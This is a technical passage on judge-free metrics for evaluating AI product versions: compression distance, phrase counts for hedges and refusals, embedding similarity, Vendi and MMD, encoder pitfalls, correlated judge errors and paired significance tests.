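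The compression ratio also depends on length. The full news articles had a ratio of 2.62, and their opening sentences had a ratio of 2.37. The order of the pooled replies can change the ratio too, because gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, roughly 5,000 words of English, and can't match a sentence that last occurred before that. The team should therefore keep the prompts in the same order for both versions.

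Normalized compression distance (NCD) compares two texts. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi, in *Clustering by Compression*, use it to group texts, music and genomes by similarity. C(x) is the compressed size of x, and xy is the two texts joined together:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose March's replies compress to 40 kilobytes, June's to 50, and both together to 70. The distance is (70 − 40) / 50 = 0.6. If the two batches had nothing in common, the joint file would take about 90 kilobytes and the distance would be 1. A distance near 0 means the batches are almost identical. (Files this large need a compressor that searches further back than gzip does.)

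NCD doesn't work on short replies. The gzip format adds at least 18 bytes to every file, nearly a third of the size of the old phone reply. Shekkizhar and Earle rejected using NCD to compare comments with posts because the comments had a median length of 22 tokens and the distances were nearly the same whether or not a comment was relevant. NCD also can't show why two batches are similar. If every reply in both batches ends with the same long disclaimer, the batches may look alike even though the answers differ.

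None of these metrics measures meaning. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) points out that stories can follow the same plot in different words. Its measure of plot variety uses a language model to compare the stories, so it isn't judge-free. The vector-based metrics in the next section capture some of what word counts miss. Nonsense can also raise variety scores. When Martínez and colleagues raised ChatGPT's temperature to 1.4 or higher, vocabulary scores rose sharply, but much of the text consisted of invalid words. Someone should read a sample of the text before treating a rise in variety as an improvement.

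### Changes in the tools, the language and the output limit

A software update can change a metric even when the replies stay the same. A new version of a word splitter may start treating "won't" as two words, or a new markdown parser may count nested list items that the old one skipped. The team should save the raw replies, record the version of every tool, and recompute the old batch whenever a tool changes. It should also compute all metrics on a small fixed set of texts, where any change in the numbers must come from the software.

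Software written for English can fail in other languages. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces may count a whole sentence as one word and report almost perfect word variety. Wu and colleagues warn that English phrase lists transfer poorly to Chinese, which also needs explicit rules for dividing text into words. Character counts need a convention too, because Hindi vowel signs, for example, can count as separate characters or as part of the letter they attach to. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a study of Hindi text, applies one convention to all its collections. Results should be reported separately for each language, since a change in the mix of users' languages could otherwise look like a change in the model.

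Output limits also distort these metrics. If the software stops every reply at 500 tokens, a version that would otherwise write 700 will appear to write 500. The counts will miss its closing questions and offers of help, and an unfinished code block can hide the layout that follows it. Removing the cut-off replies lowers the measured length further, because those are the longest ones. The team should report the share of replies that hit the limit and raise the limit if that share is more than a few percent.

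### Phrase lists and reporting rules

There are two common ways to count hedges, apologies, praise and refusals. One is response incidence, which Wu and colleagues define as the share of replies that contain a pattern at least once. The other is the number of occurrences per thousand words. The two can give different results when reply length changes.

Suppose 20 of 100 replies open with "Great question!" in both March and June, while the average reply grows from 200 words to 400. Incidence stays at 20%, but the rate per thousand words falls from 1 to 0.5, which looks like an improvement although users get the phrase just as often. Incidence can mislead for hedges, which can occur anywhere in a reply. If a model hedges twice per thousand words at random points, about 33% of 200-word replies contain a hedge, compared with 55% of 400-word replies, so hedging seems to increase with length although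 its rate is constant. Incidence is the better measure for openings and refusals, and the rate is better for phrases scattered through the text. A report should include the average reply length with either measure.

Phrase lists also produce false matches. A search for "I can't help" finds refusals, but also "I can't help but admire your plan". If a user asks for a letter to an annoyed customer, the model may write "I'm sorry" as part of the letter, not as an apology to the user. Excluding quotations and code blocks removes some of these errors, as does searching for praise and refusals only in the first two sentences.

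Phrase lists also miss some cases. "That's outside what I can do" is a refusal that contains none of the usual phrases, and a search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe misses the same word with a curly one. If developers train a model to avoid the listed phrases, the count may fall even though the model continues the habit with different wording.

To estimate these errors, people can read a random sample of replies that match the list and another of replies that don't. Suppose a refusal list matches 10% of replies, 80% of the matches are real refusals, and 5% of the other replies refuse in different words. The true refusal rate is then

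0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%

The list misses 4.5 of those 12.5 points, or more than a third of all refusals. The team should repeat this check for each version, because a new model may refuse in new ways.

A correctly matched phrase may still be appropriate in context. An apology is appropriate after a real mistake, so a rise in apologies could mean that the model is making more mistakes or admitting more of them. Wu and colleagues therefore propose a second figure, the share of replies in which a person judges at least one use of the phrase unnecessary or inappropriate. This takes human labor, but it distinguishes habitual uses of the phrase from useful ones.

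Under their reporting rules, a report should also explain how the search handles word endings, punctuation and repeated matches, and give the number of replies and the window size of any vocabulary measure. It should keep final answers separate from reasoning and progress messages, since a phrase that is common in a model's reasoning may never appear in its answers. It should also record the exact model name, settings and time of collection. On September 25, 2026, Xiaomi replaced the model behind its MiMo-V2.6-Pro service to reduce repeated tool calls, but kept the same name. Without collection times, a team comparing two batches from that service could not tell whether they came from the same model.

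## Computing embedding metrics

The vectors behind an embedding metric come from an encoder. It splits a text into tokens, computes a vector for each token that also reflects the words around it, and combines these into a single vector, often by averaging. Two texts can then be compared by cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, here 0.4.

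A team can use this formula to compare an answer with a reference answer, old answers with new ones, or several answers to one prompt with each other. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used it to study methods of steering a model toward a concept such as "carrot". They compared each generated text with the concept's name, the prompt, and the model's other texts.

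### Similarity to a reference answer

The simplest method encodes the answer and the reference as vectors and takes the cosine of the two. BERTScore instead matches each token in the answer to the reference token with the most similar vector, and averages these similarities to get the precision, P. Doing the same for each token in the reference gives the recall, R. The two are usually combined as F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Extra material in the answer tends to lower precision, and omissions tend to lower recall. For example, if the reference is "Restart the router" and the answer is "Restart the router and wait", recall is high but "and wait" lowers precision.

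Some software uses embedding similarity to decide whether an answer is correct. An evaluator in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building AI applications, by default accepts an answer if its cosine similarity to the reference is at least 0.8. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested this rule with nine encoder setups on a small set of purpose-built pairs. The rule accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, and its acceptance rate for right answers was at most 17.5 percentage points higher. A team should not use such a cutoff to decide whether individual answers are correct.

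### Spread among answers to one prompt

To measure how varied a model's answers are, a team can sample n answers to the same prompt and average the distance over all pairs:

D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

The Vendi score instead estimates how many distinct answers there effectively are. It starts from the n × n table of cosine similarities, divides every entry by n, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1 and show how the similarity divides among independent directions. The score is

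VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where a zero eigenvalue contributes nothing. Three small cases show how it works.

| Three answers | Eigenvalues | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two identical, one orthogonal to them | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.67 | 1.89 |
| All mutually orthogonal | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 3 |

For identical answers, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the score is exp(0) = 1. For three orthogonal answers, each eigenvalue is 1/3, so the sum is −3 × (1/3) × ln(1/3) = ln 3 and the score is exp(ln 3) = 3.

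The Vendi score can distinguish cases that the mean distance can't. Suppose a model gives four answers, two copies each of two templates with orthogonal embeddings. The mean distance is 0.67 and the Vendi score is 2. Four different answers with a cosine of 1/3 between every pair also have a mean distance of 0.67, but their Vendi score is 3.46.

The embeddings of real answers to the same prompt are much closer together than orthogonal vectors. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 16 answers from a base model had a mean distance of 0.32 and a Vendi score of about 3.4, averaged over prompts and tasks. The Vendi score can't exceed the number of answers, so comparing two versions of a product requires the same number of answers per prompt from each.

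### Sampling the same model twice

To compare two versions, a team can measure the embedding distance between the old and new answers to each prompt and average it over all prompts. Sampling alone produces some distance, so the team needs a baseline, as with word overlap. It can get one by running the old version twice on the same prompts with production settings and computing the same average.

Suppose the old version's two runs are 0.12 apart on average, and the old and new versions are 0.17 apart. The difference of 0.05 looks like a change in content, but the new version may simply vary more from run to run. The team should therefore also run the new version twice and calculate

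excess = d(old, new) − [d(old, old) + d(new, new)] / 2

If the new version's two runs are 0.20 apart, the excess is 0.17 − 0.16 = 0.01. Most of the apparent change is then greater variety, which the team should report separately.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) generalizes this calculation. It replaces cosine with a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two texts:

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

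The prime marks a second, independent answer from the same version. With cosine as the kernel, MMD² is exactly twice the excess. It depends only on each version's average vector, computed after scaling every vector to length 1, so it can miss a change that leaves that average the same. Suppose half the old answers have the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and half have (0.6, −0.8, 0), while the new answers are split evenly between (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Both averages are (0.6, 0, 0), so the MMD is zero even though no new answer matches an old one.

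A Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), detects this change. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.639 within each version and 0.527 between them, so MMD² is about 0.22. The Gaussian kernel is "characteristic". *AgentProv* (2026) explains that this means the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. This applies to the distributions of vectors, so the MMD still can't distinguish two texts with the same vector.

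*AgentProv*, which audits AI agents by their choice of tools, counts two choices as similar only if they came from the same prompt template. An embedding metric needs the same restriction, because otherwise differences between prompts will outweigh differences between versions.

The baseline can be large. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied MMD to short completions and found that two instances of the same model could be far apart, even from a reputable provider. Its kernel counted matching tokens position by position, so one extra word early in a completion could misalign everything after it. An embedding kernel should be less sensitive to such shifts, but the team still needs to measure its own baseline.

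### Negations and wrong numbers

Small edits that reverse an answer's meaning barely change its embedding. Frias audited a safety check designed to flag a rewritten instruction as changed in meaning when its cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. The check caught none of 56 rewrites that altered the meaning. One replaced "Withhold the study drug" with "Administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. A different cutoff would not have helped much, because these rewrites scored 0.83 or higher and 15 faithful ones scored between 0.87 and 0.99.

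Cosine similarity often rates a reversed instruction as closer to the original than a paraphrase is, because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but replace most of the words when they paraphrase it. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which two long sentences that differ only by the words "very well" have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98.

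The vectors contain some information about negation. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept the same number of original words, the two best encoders scored the paraphrase above the reversal 79% to 90% of the time, though each task had only ten pairs of each kind. The safety check still did no better than chance with one of these encoders, because real rewrites aren't matched for how many original words they keep. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that further training on synthetic examples makes an encoder much better at negation, so a specialized encoder may be worth testing.

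Embeddings also capture numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) used 1,000 finance questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the answers gave Alice a 20% stake or a 5% stake. Across 13 encoders and several number formats, the correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

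*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 encoders on physical quantities and found that similarity depended heavily on spelling. Two of the most popular encoders placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". Larger and more recent models were not clearly better.

An embedding metric could stay flat while a medical product starts giving wrong doses. A better judge-free check for dosing errors is a program that extracts the numbers from each answer and compares them with the expected ones.

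### Length and topic

Some encoders give longer texts more similar vectors, whatever the texts are about. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 long Reddit comments to the same number of words and calculated the average similarity between them, repeating this for lengths from 10 to 150 words.

| Encoder | Average cosine of two random comments | Average cosine as length goes from 10 to 150 words |
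|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.924 | Rises from 0.904 to 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.520 | Rises from 0.452 to 0.612 |
| mpnet | 0.111 | Stays between 0.125 and 0.151 |

DeBERTa was never trained to compare texts, but BGE was, so choosing an encoder made for the purpose doesn't guarantee protection.

The effect of comment length on measured similarity was large enough to create a false finding. In an earlier study with DeBERTa, Liu had concluded that conservatives' comments, but not liberals', became more alike after ChatGPT's release. Cutting comments at 150 words instead of 10 raised similarity by eight times the reported change. As a placebo test, Liu and Shu then replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. This removed any real trend in content, but 81% of the difference between the groups remained.

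Researchers disagree about the cause. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that mixed content matters more than length, because averaging sentences on different subjects pulls a text's vector toward the middle. The cutting experiment can't separate the two explanations, since a longer excerpt also contains more content. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no length effect strong enough to matter in the encoder it tested. The size of the effect depends on the encoder, so the team should repeat the cutting experiment on long answers from its own product.

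Topic also strongly affects similarity. In one of the two Reddit forums, the prominence of each week's main topic explained 78% of the weekly variation in similarity. If a team measures live traffic, answers may look more alike in tax season because more users are asking about taxes. Using the same prompts for both versions prevents this.

A common correction subtracts the average vector from every text and rescales the results to length 1, but this can reverse a finding. Liu and Shu tried it on data from an experiment in which writers who received an idea from an AI produced more similar stories. After the correction, the stories appeared less similar with all three encoders. The excess distance defined above doesn't need this correction because anything that all the vectors share cancels out, though a difference in length between the two versions can still affect it.

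### Changing the encoder

A cosine of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing the encoder. Based on the averages in the table, it would be unusually low for two random comments under DeBERTa and very high under mpnet. The Vendi score also depends on the encoder. Three comments have a score of 1.27 at DeBERTa's average similarity of 0.924 and 2.96 at mpnet's average of 0.111.

These differences in scale don't show which encoder is better. Gao and colleagues found that the mean distance between sentences in the same set was about 0.2 with one encoder, 0.6 with another and 0.8 with a third, although the three perform about equally well in practice. If a team switched from the first encoder to the third, its measure of variety would quadruple even if its answers stayed the same.

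Mixing vectors from two encoders is even worse. According to Google's documentation page *Embeddings*, vectors from the company's two current encoders are incompatible, and users who upgrade must encode all their data again. In *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025), searching a database of old vectors with queries from a new encoder found only 59% to 72% as many of the right texts as encoding everything again. Adding a small conversion model raised this to more than 95%, but an embedding metric requires accurate distances, which aren't necessary for finding the right neighbors. With a few thousand saved answers, it is safer to run them all through the new encoder.

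A provider may also withdraw a hosted encoder. In *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, users report that calls to two older encoders now fail, and a reply confirms that Google has deprecated both. Keeping a copy of an encoder with public weights avoids this risk.

The settings need to stay fixed too. Google tells users to apply the same task label, such as "sentence similarity", to all the texts they compare. Its newer encoder processes at most 8,192 tokens and drops the rest without warning, while the older one has a limit of 2,048. If answers grow past the limit, the metric will miss any change beyond it.

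### Whether an embedding metric is judge-free

An encoder is a trained model, and some are adapted from the same language models that serve as judges. Embedding metrics still count as judge-free because the encoder doesn't rate quality. But adding a cutoff for correctness, as the LlamaIndex evaluator does, uses the encoder as a judge even though it can't follow a rubric.

A judge-free metric may not be fully independent of the judge. For example, an encoder built on a Qwen model may miss the same things as a Qwen judge, so an encoder from another model family is safer. Even that encoder has learned from data which differences between texts matter, whereas counting words involves no learning.

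Some evidence suggests that a separate encoder can add a small amount of information about a judge's errors. In *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, Ehara had two language models rate the difficulty of 10,004 English sentences, then used a small encoder to flag ratings that fit poorly with the rest. The flags predicted disagreement with human raters with scores of 0.54 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.54 to 0.57 for the judges' own word probabilities. The encoder did better than the probabilities against one human rater and slightly worse against the other.

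The team should pin the encoder to one version and test it on a fixed set of text pairs, including paraphrases, unrelated texts, reversed instructions, changed numbers, and long answers with shortened copies. Testing an encoder on these pairs before adopting it shows which changes it can detect. If reversed instructions score as high as paraphrases, for example, the metric can't be used to check meaning. Before each later comparison, the team should encode the same pairs again and find the cause of any shift beyond rounding error.

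## Checking that a metric is independent and informative

A judge-free metric is a useful check only if it is informative, meaning it tracks quality or something else the team cares about, and if its errors fall on different cases from the judge's. A coin flip meets only the second condition, and a second copy of the judge meets only the first because it repeats the judge's errors.

### How often two signals are wrong together

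Suppose two signals each give a verdict on whether a new answer is better or worse than an old one. A judge does this directly. A metric does it once the team attaches a rule, such as treating more repeated phrases as a decline. If the signals are wrong in shares e₁ and e₂ of cases, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

The first term is the probability if the errors are independent, and the second is the amount that shared errors add. When both error rates are 0.2, the square root is 0.16, so the probability rises from 0.04 at r = 0 to 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.152 at r = 0.7.

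| Error correlation r | Both wrong | Signals agree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.680 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.088 | 0.776 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 0.152 | 0.904 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 20% |

If two signals are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of cases, and agreement cuts the chance that the first is wrong from 20% to 6%. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.7, they agree on about 90% of cases, but agreement cuts that chance only to 17%. When two signals with 80% accuracy agree on 90% of cases, their errors must therefore overlap heavily.

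Estimating r requires human labels. Suppose people label 200 pairs of answers, the judge is wrong on 40, the metric's rule is wrong on 60, and both are wrong on 24. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 12 pairs. Solving the formula for r gives (0.12 − 0.06) / √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.33, so the metric is a partly independent check.

### Why extra judges add little

Many teams that doubt a judge add more judges and take a majority vote. Yang and colleagues tested this by sampling the same judge several times on each pair of answers. Errors in repeated votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges on LLMBar and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

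That judge was right less than half the time, so a majority of five independent votes would have been right even less often, about 43% of the time. The effect of correlation is clearer with a better judge. If a judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of five independent votes would be right 94% of the time. Under Yang and colleagues' model of correlated votes, an error correlation of 0.7 reduces that to about 81%, barely better than a single vote. Their model predicted the accuracy of every repeated-vote jury to within 2 percentage points, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9.

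The correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 apply to repeated votes from one judge. Juries of different models also did worse than expected if their errors were independent, so mixing model families under the same prompt did not remove the dependence.

Shared training may increase the overlap. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026) had three small models judge answers to statistics questions. They had fine-tuned two of the judges on statistics textbooks, and those two judges' scores correlated at 0.85. The third judge's scores correlated with the other two at only 0.44 and 0.56, but it was also the least accurate, which would lower its correlation with any competent judge.

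Judges can also disagree a great deal. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) used six judges to assess chatbot answers in areas such as financial advice. Unlike the other five, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. A majority vote would hide this difference in how the judges interpret "safe". The study had no human labels, so it can't show which interpretation is better.

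The same study gives an extreme example of why agreement rates need correcting for chance. When the judge Command A assessed the same answers in six languages, its verdicts on whether an answer was a refusal matched 99.9% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.00 because almost none of the answers were refusals. Similarly, a judge score and a metric that both stay flat in most weeks will agree in most weeks, even if neither can detect a real change.

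### When length biases both signals

Judge-free metrics can share errors with other signals too. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this for methods that estimate how unsure a model is of its answer. Researchers test such a method by checking whether it assigns more uncertainty to wrong answers. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Many studies label answers as correct or wrong by their word overlap or embedding similarity with a reference answer.

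Santilli and colleagues prove that labeling errors unrelated to the uncertainty scores make the AUROC noisier and at worst pull it toward 0.5, without favoring any method. Errors that correlate with the uncertainty scores make the AUROC systematically too high or too low.

An uncertainty method can score well only because it shares a bias with the metric that labels the answers. Suppose there are four answers, one short and correct, one long and correct, one short and wrong, and one long and wrong. A useless method that treats longer answers as less certain has an AUROC of 0.5, counting ties as half. If the labeling metric penalizes length and marks the long correct answer wrong, the method ranks the only answer still labeled correct as more certain than the two long answers and tied with the short wrong one, so its AUROC rises to 2.5/3 = 0.83. If the metric mislabels the short correct answer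 instead, the AUROC falls to 0.17. When both mistakes are equally likely, the average is still 0.5.

The experiments covered eight uncertainty methods, four models and four sets of questions. One common method multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, which makes long answers look uncertain. The F1 version of ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, penalizes extra words, so it tends to mark long answers wrong. To show the effect of this shared bias, the experiments included plain answer length as if it were an uncertainty method. Length was competitive with the real methods when word overlap or embeddings supplied the correctness labels, but it came last when an LLM judge supplied them.

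The judge also agreed with human annotators better than ROUGE-L F1 did. On 450 answers, its kappa with four annotators was 0.80 to 0.85, about the same as the annotators' agreement with one another. ROUGE-L F1 had a kappa of zero at a cutoff of 0.5, which several earlier studies had used. The judge showed no length bias on these questions, but they had short, factual answers and it could see the reference. It might still be biased on open-ended answers, where padding tests have found strong biases in some judges.

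A judge score and a metric such as the number of distinct words per answer can correlate simply because both depend on answer length. If each correlates with length at 0.6 and they have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A team should therefore calculate each signal's correlation with length before treating their agreement as confirmation.

### How well metrics track human grades

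Three studies compared both metrics and judges with human grades. Nagarkar and colleagues used five models' answers to 50 statistics questions. *BenGER*, the German legal benchmark, used 45 case solutions, each graded by three reviewers who did not know who or what had written it. The third row of the table gives the results of Santilli and colleagues. METEOR and ROUGE, like BLEU, measure word overlap with a reference.

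| Task | Measure of agreement | Judge-free metrics | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics questions | Kendall's τ | BLEU 0.10, sentence embeddings 0.08, BERTScore 0.02 | 0.30 to 0.54 |
| German legal cases | Pearson correlation | METEOR 0.72, BLEU 0.70, ROUGE 0.68, sentence embeddings 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Short factual questions | Cohen's kappa | ROUGE-L F1 0 to 0.47, depending on the cutoff; ROUGE-L recall 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.80 to 0.85 |

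The rows use different measures, so scores can only be compared within a row. The judges did better in all three rows, by a wide margin on the statistics questions and a small one on the legal cases. With 45 solutions, the 95% interval for BLEU's 0.70 runs from about 0.51 to 0.82, which includes the judge's 0.76. On the 15 solutions written by language models, METEOR tracked the human grades more closely than the judge did (0.78 compared with 0.64), but 15 solutions are too few to establish a difference.

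Word overlap probably works in German law because the exams follow a fixed structure and good solutions cite the same statutes. Statistics answers vary more. In one question, the reference gives the probability as 0.375, and a word-overlap formula counts a correct answer of 3/8 as a mismatch. The judges made worse mistakes on some questions. One judge gave a solution 3.5 out of 5 for correctness when it put a gambler's chance of winning at about 5% and the right answer was 25%.

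A metric can also become less informative when the format changes. In *BenGER*, BLEU's correlation with the judge's scores was 0.58 on long case solutions written by language models but only 0.13 on short legal questions. A team should therefore compare its metrics with human grades on the kind of output it evaluates.

A small average error is weak evidence that a metric is informative when most human ratings are similar. Alam and colleagues compared their small scoring models with human ratings of 8,617 texts in six languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, their best model was off by 0.78 points on average, compared with 0.92 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.01 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which served as judges. But most human ratings were 4 or 5, so a program that gave every text the same high score might also have a small average error. The best model and Gemini 3 Flash also scored almost the same share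 of texts within a point of the human rating (74% and 73%).

These models were also trained on GPT-4.1's ratings and may have inherited its errors. GPT-4.1 gave the training summaries an average of 1.62 for informativeness, while people gave the test summaries an average of 4.24. The texts were different, so the gap doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 was too harsh. Still, the best scoring model had its largest error, 1.09 points, on summarization, which was also the only task where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did better.

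Imajo, Hirano and colleagues (2025) report the highest correlation, in *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis*. They asked models 50 questions in Japanese that call for answers of about 100 characters, such as "What is renewable energy?" For each question, they had collected 1,000 reference answers from three large models. One score measures how common an answer's character sequences are among the references, another penalizes rare sequences as likely errors, and a third counts required key terms. Across about 50 models, the average of the three scores had a correlation of 0.99 with scores from a GPT-4o judge.

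The 0.99 measures agreement with a judge, so it would stay high if the judge and the benchmark shared the same errors. It also compares whole models, from very weak to very strong, and such comparisons usually give much higher correlations than comparisons of single answers. On one set of cases in *BenGER*, BERTScore and the judge's scores correlated at 0.37 across individual answers, but their rankings of 12 models correlated at 0.97. Averaging removes much of the noise in single answers. Two successive versions of a product usually differ far less than 12 assorted models, so a metric that ranks those models well may still fail to show which version is better.

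To find out whether a metric adds anything to a particular judge, a team can combine the two. If the judge correlates with human grades at a, the metric correlates with them at b, and the judge and metric correlate with each other at c, the best weighted sum correlates with the grades at

R = √((a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²))

With a = 0.76 and b = 0.70, R is 0.84 if c is 0.53, but only 0.78 if c is 0.80. The metric is equally informative in both cases, but in the second it mostly measures what the judge already measures.

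### The residual test

A metric and a judge could both track human grades partly because both reward text that resembles the reference. *BenGER* tests for this by subtracting the average human grade from the judge's score and correlating the difference with each metric. The correlation should be positive if the judge overrates reference-like text, but it was −0.54 for BLEU, −0.44 for ROUGE and −0.43 for METEOR. The researchers conclude that the judge gives less credit for high overlap with the reference than people do.

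A judge that merely uses a narrower range of scores would also produce negative correlations. In this invented example, the judge ranks four solutions in the same order as people do, and its scores don't depend on overlap, but they are closer to 50 than people's scores.

| Solution | Human grade | Judge's score | Overlap with reference | Judge minus human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 | 0.1 | +15 |
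| B | 40 | 45 | 0.2 | +5 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 0.3 | −5 |
| D | 80 | 65 | 0.4 | −15 |

The residual has a correlation of −1 with overlap. Good solutions have more overlap, and the judge underrates good solutions because of its narrow range.

Whether this could explain the *BenGER* result depends on how widely the scores vary. Let u be the standard deviation of the judge's scores divided by that of the human grades. For judge J, human grade H and metric M, the residual correlation is

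corr(J − H, M) = (u × r_JM − r_HM) / √(u² + 1 − 2u × r_JH)

where r_JH is the correlation between judge and human grades, and so on. *BenGER* gives r_JH as 0.76. If overlap affects the judge only through the quality that people also see, then r_JM = r_JH × r_HM, which for BLEU is 0.76 × 0.70 = 0.53. The table shows the correlations that such an unbiased judge would produce.

| Metric | Reported | Judge's spread equals human spread | Judge's spread is three quarters of it |
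|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.54 | −0.24 | −0.46 |
| ROUGE | −0.44 | −0.24 | −0.45 |
| METEOR | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.48 |

Even with equal spreads, the correlations are negative, because a judge with random errors only partly tracks the human grades. With a spread three quarters as wide, all three correlations are close to the reported values, given a sample of only 45.

The judge's scores probably varied less than the human grades. They differed from the human averages by 10.8 points on average. Combined with the correlation of 0.76, that implies a standard deviation of roughly 20 points for the human grades. The judge's scores for the benchmark's full set of 220 human-written solutions had a standard deviation of about 16 points. The comparison is rough because it combines two samples.

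Noise in the human grades somewhat weakens the explanation that the judge's scores span a narrow range. The three-reviewer averages had a reliability of 0.84, where 1 would mean no noise. With that much noise, the judge's spread would have to be as narrow as about 60% of the human spread to produce correlations near −0.5. A narrow range therefore explains some of the negative correlation and could explain all of it. The result is still evidence against a strong preference for reference-like text, but it doesn't establish that the judge undervalues such text. The judge could even have a mild preference for it that the narrow range hides.

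A better test is to regress the judge's score on both the human grade and the metric, as in the earlier regression for stylistic similarity. The coefficient on the human grade accounts for any difference in range, so the coefficient on the metric measures how the judge's score changes with overlap among solutions with the same human grade. As before, noisy human grades can make the metric's coefficient too high, and collecting more reviews per answer reduces this problem.

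### Predicting where the judge is unreliable

Text features can also show where a judge's score deserves less trust. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a judge's score as reliable if it falls within a set tolerance of the human score. For each judge, task and criterion, they train a small statistical model to predict reliability from features such as word count, readability, variety of vocabulary, and the topic suggested by the text's embedding.

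The researchers applied this to ten judges that scored summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. For each text, their system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. When the criterion was whether an answer stuck to its documents, this weighted average had a Kendall's τ of 0.68 with human scores, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten. When the criterion was completeness, τ rose from 0.42 for the best single judge to 0.54 on one dataset, but only from 0.43 to 0.44 on another.

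Judges became less reliable as answers got longer and their wording became less predictable. Length may not be the direct cause, because many long answers were partly supported by the documents, which is harder to judge, while short answers were mostly either fully supported or badly unsupported. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as two stronger judges on short answers but gave top marks to many unsupported long ones.

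This method requires human scores for training, and the trained models transferred only partly to new subject areas. Some features may work because they reveal which dataset a text came from, which doesn't help on a new product. A team should therefore train and test such a model on its own outputs.

With a few hundred labeled answers, a simpler version is to group them by length and calculate how often the judge agrees with people in each group. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 85% of short answers and 70% of long ones. If a new version of the product raises the share of long answers from 20% to 50%, expected agreement falls from 82% to about 78%, even though the judge hasn't changed. A rise in average length is therefore a reason to check the judge again on the new answers, whatever scores it gives them.

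## Testing for a difference and holding length constant

When a team compares two versions of a product, the judge's score and every metric will differ a little by chance. The team first has to test whether each number changed by more than its usual noise. If the score and answer length both rose, the team then has to estimate how much of the higher score comes from length alone.

### Pairing answers by prompt

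As with embedding metrics, both versions should answer the same prompts. This invented example compares words per reply and shows how much noise that can remove.

| Prompt | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| B | 120 | 135 | +15 |
| C | 200 | 205 | +5 |
| D | 430 | 440 | +10 |
| Average | 200 | 210 | +10 |

If the team treats the two columns as separate groups, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 117 words, so a gain of 10 looks like noise. The paired differences vary much less:

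SE = (standard deviation of the differences) / √(number of prompts) = 4.1 / √4 ≈ 2

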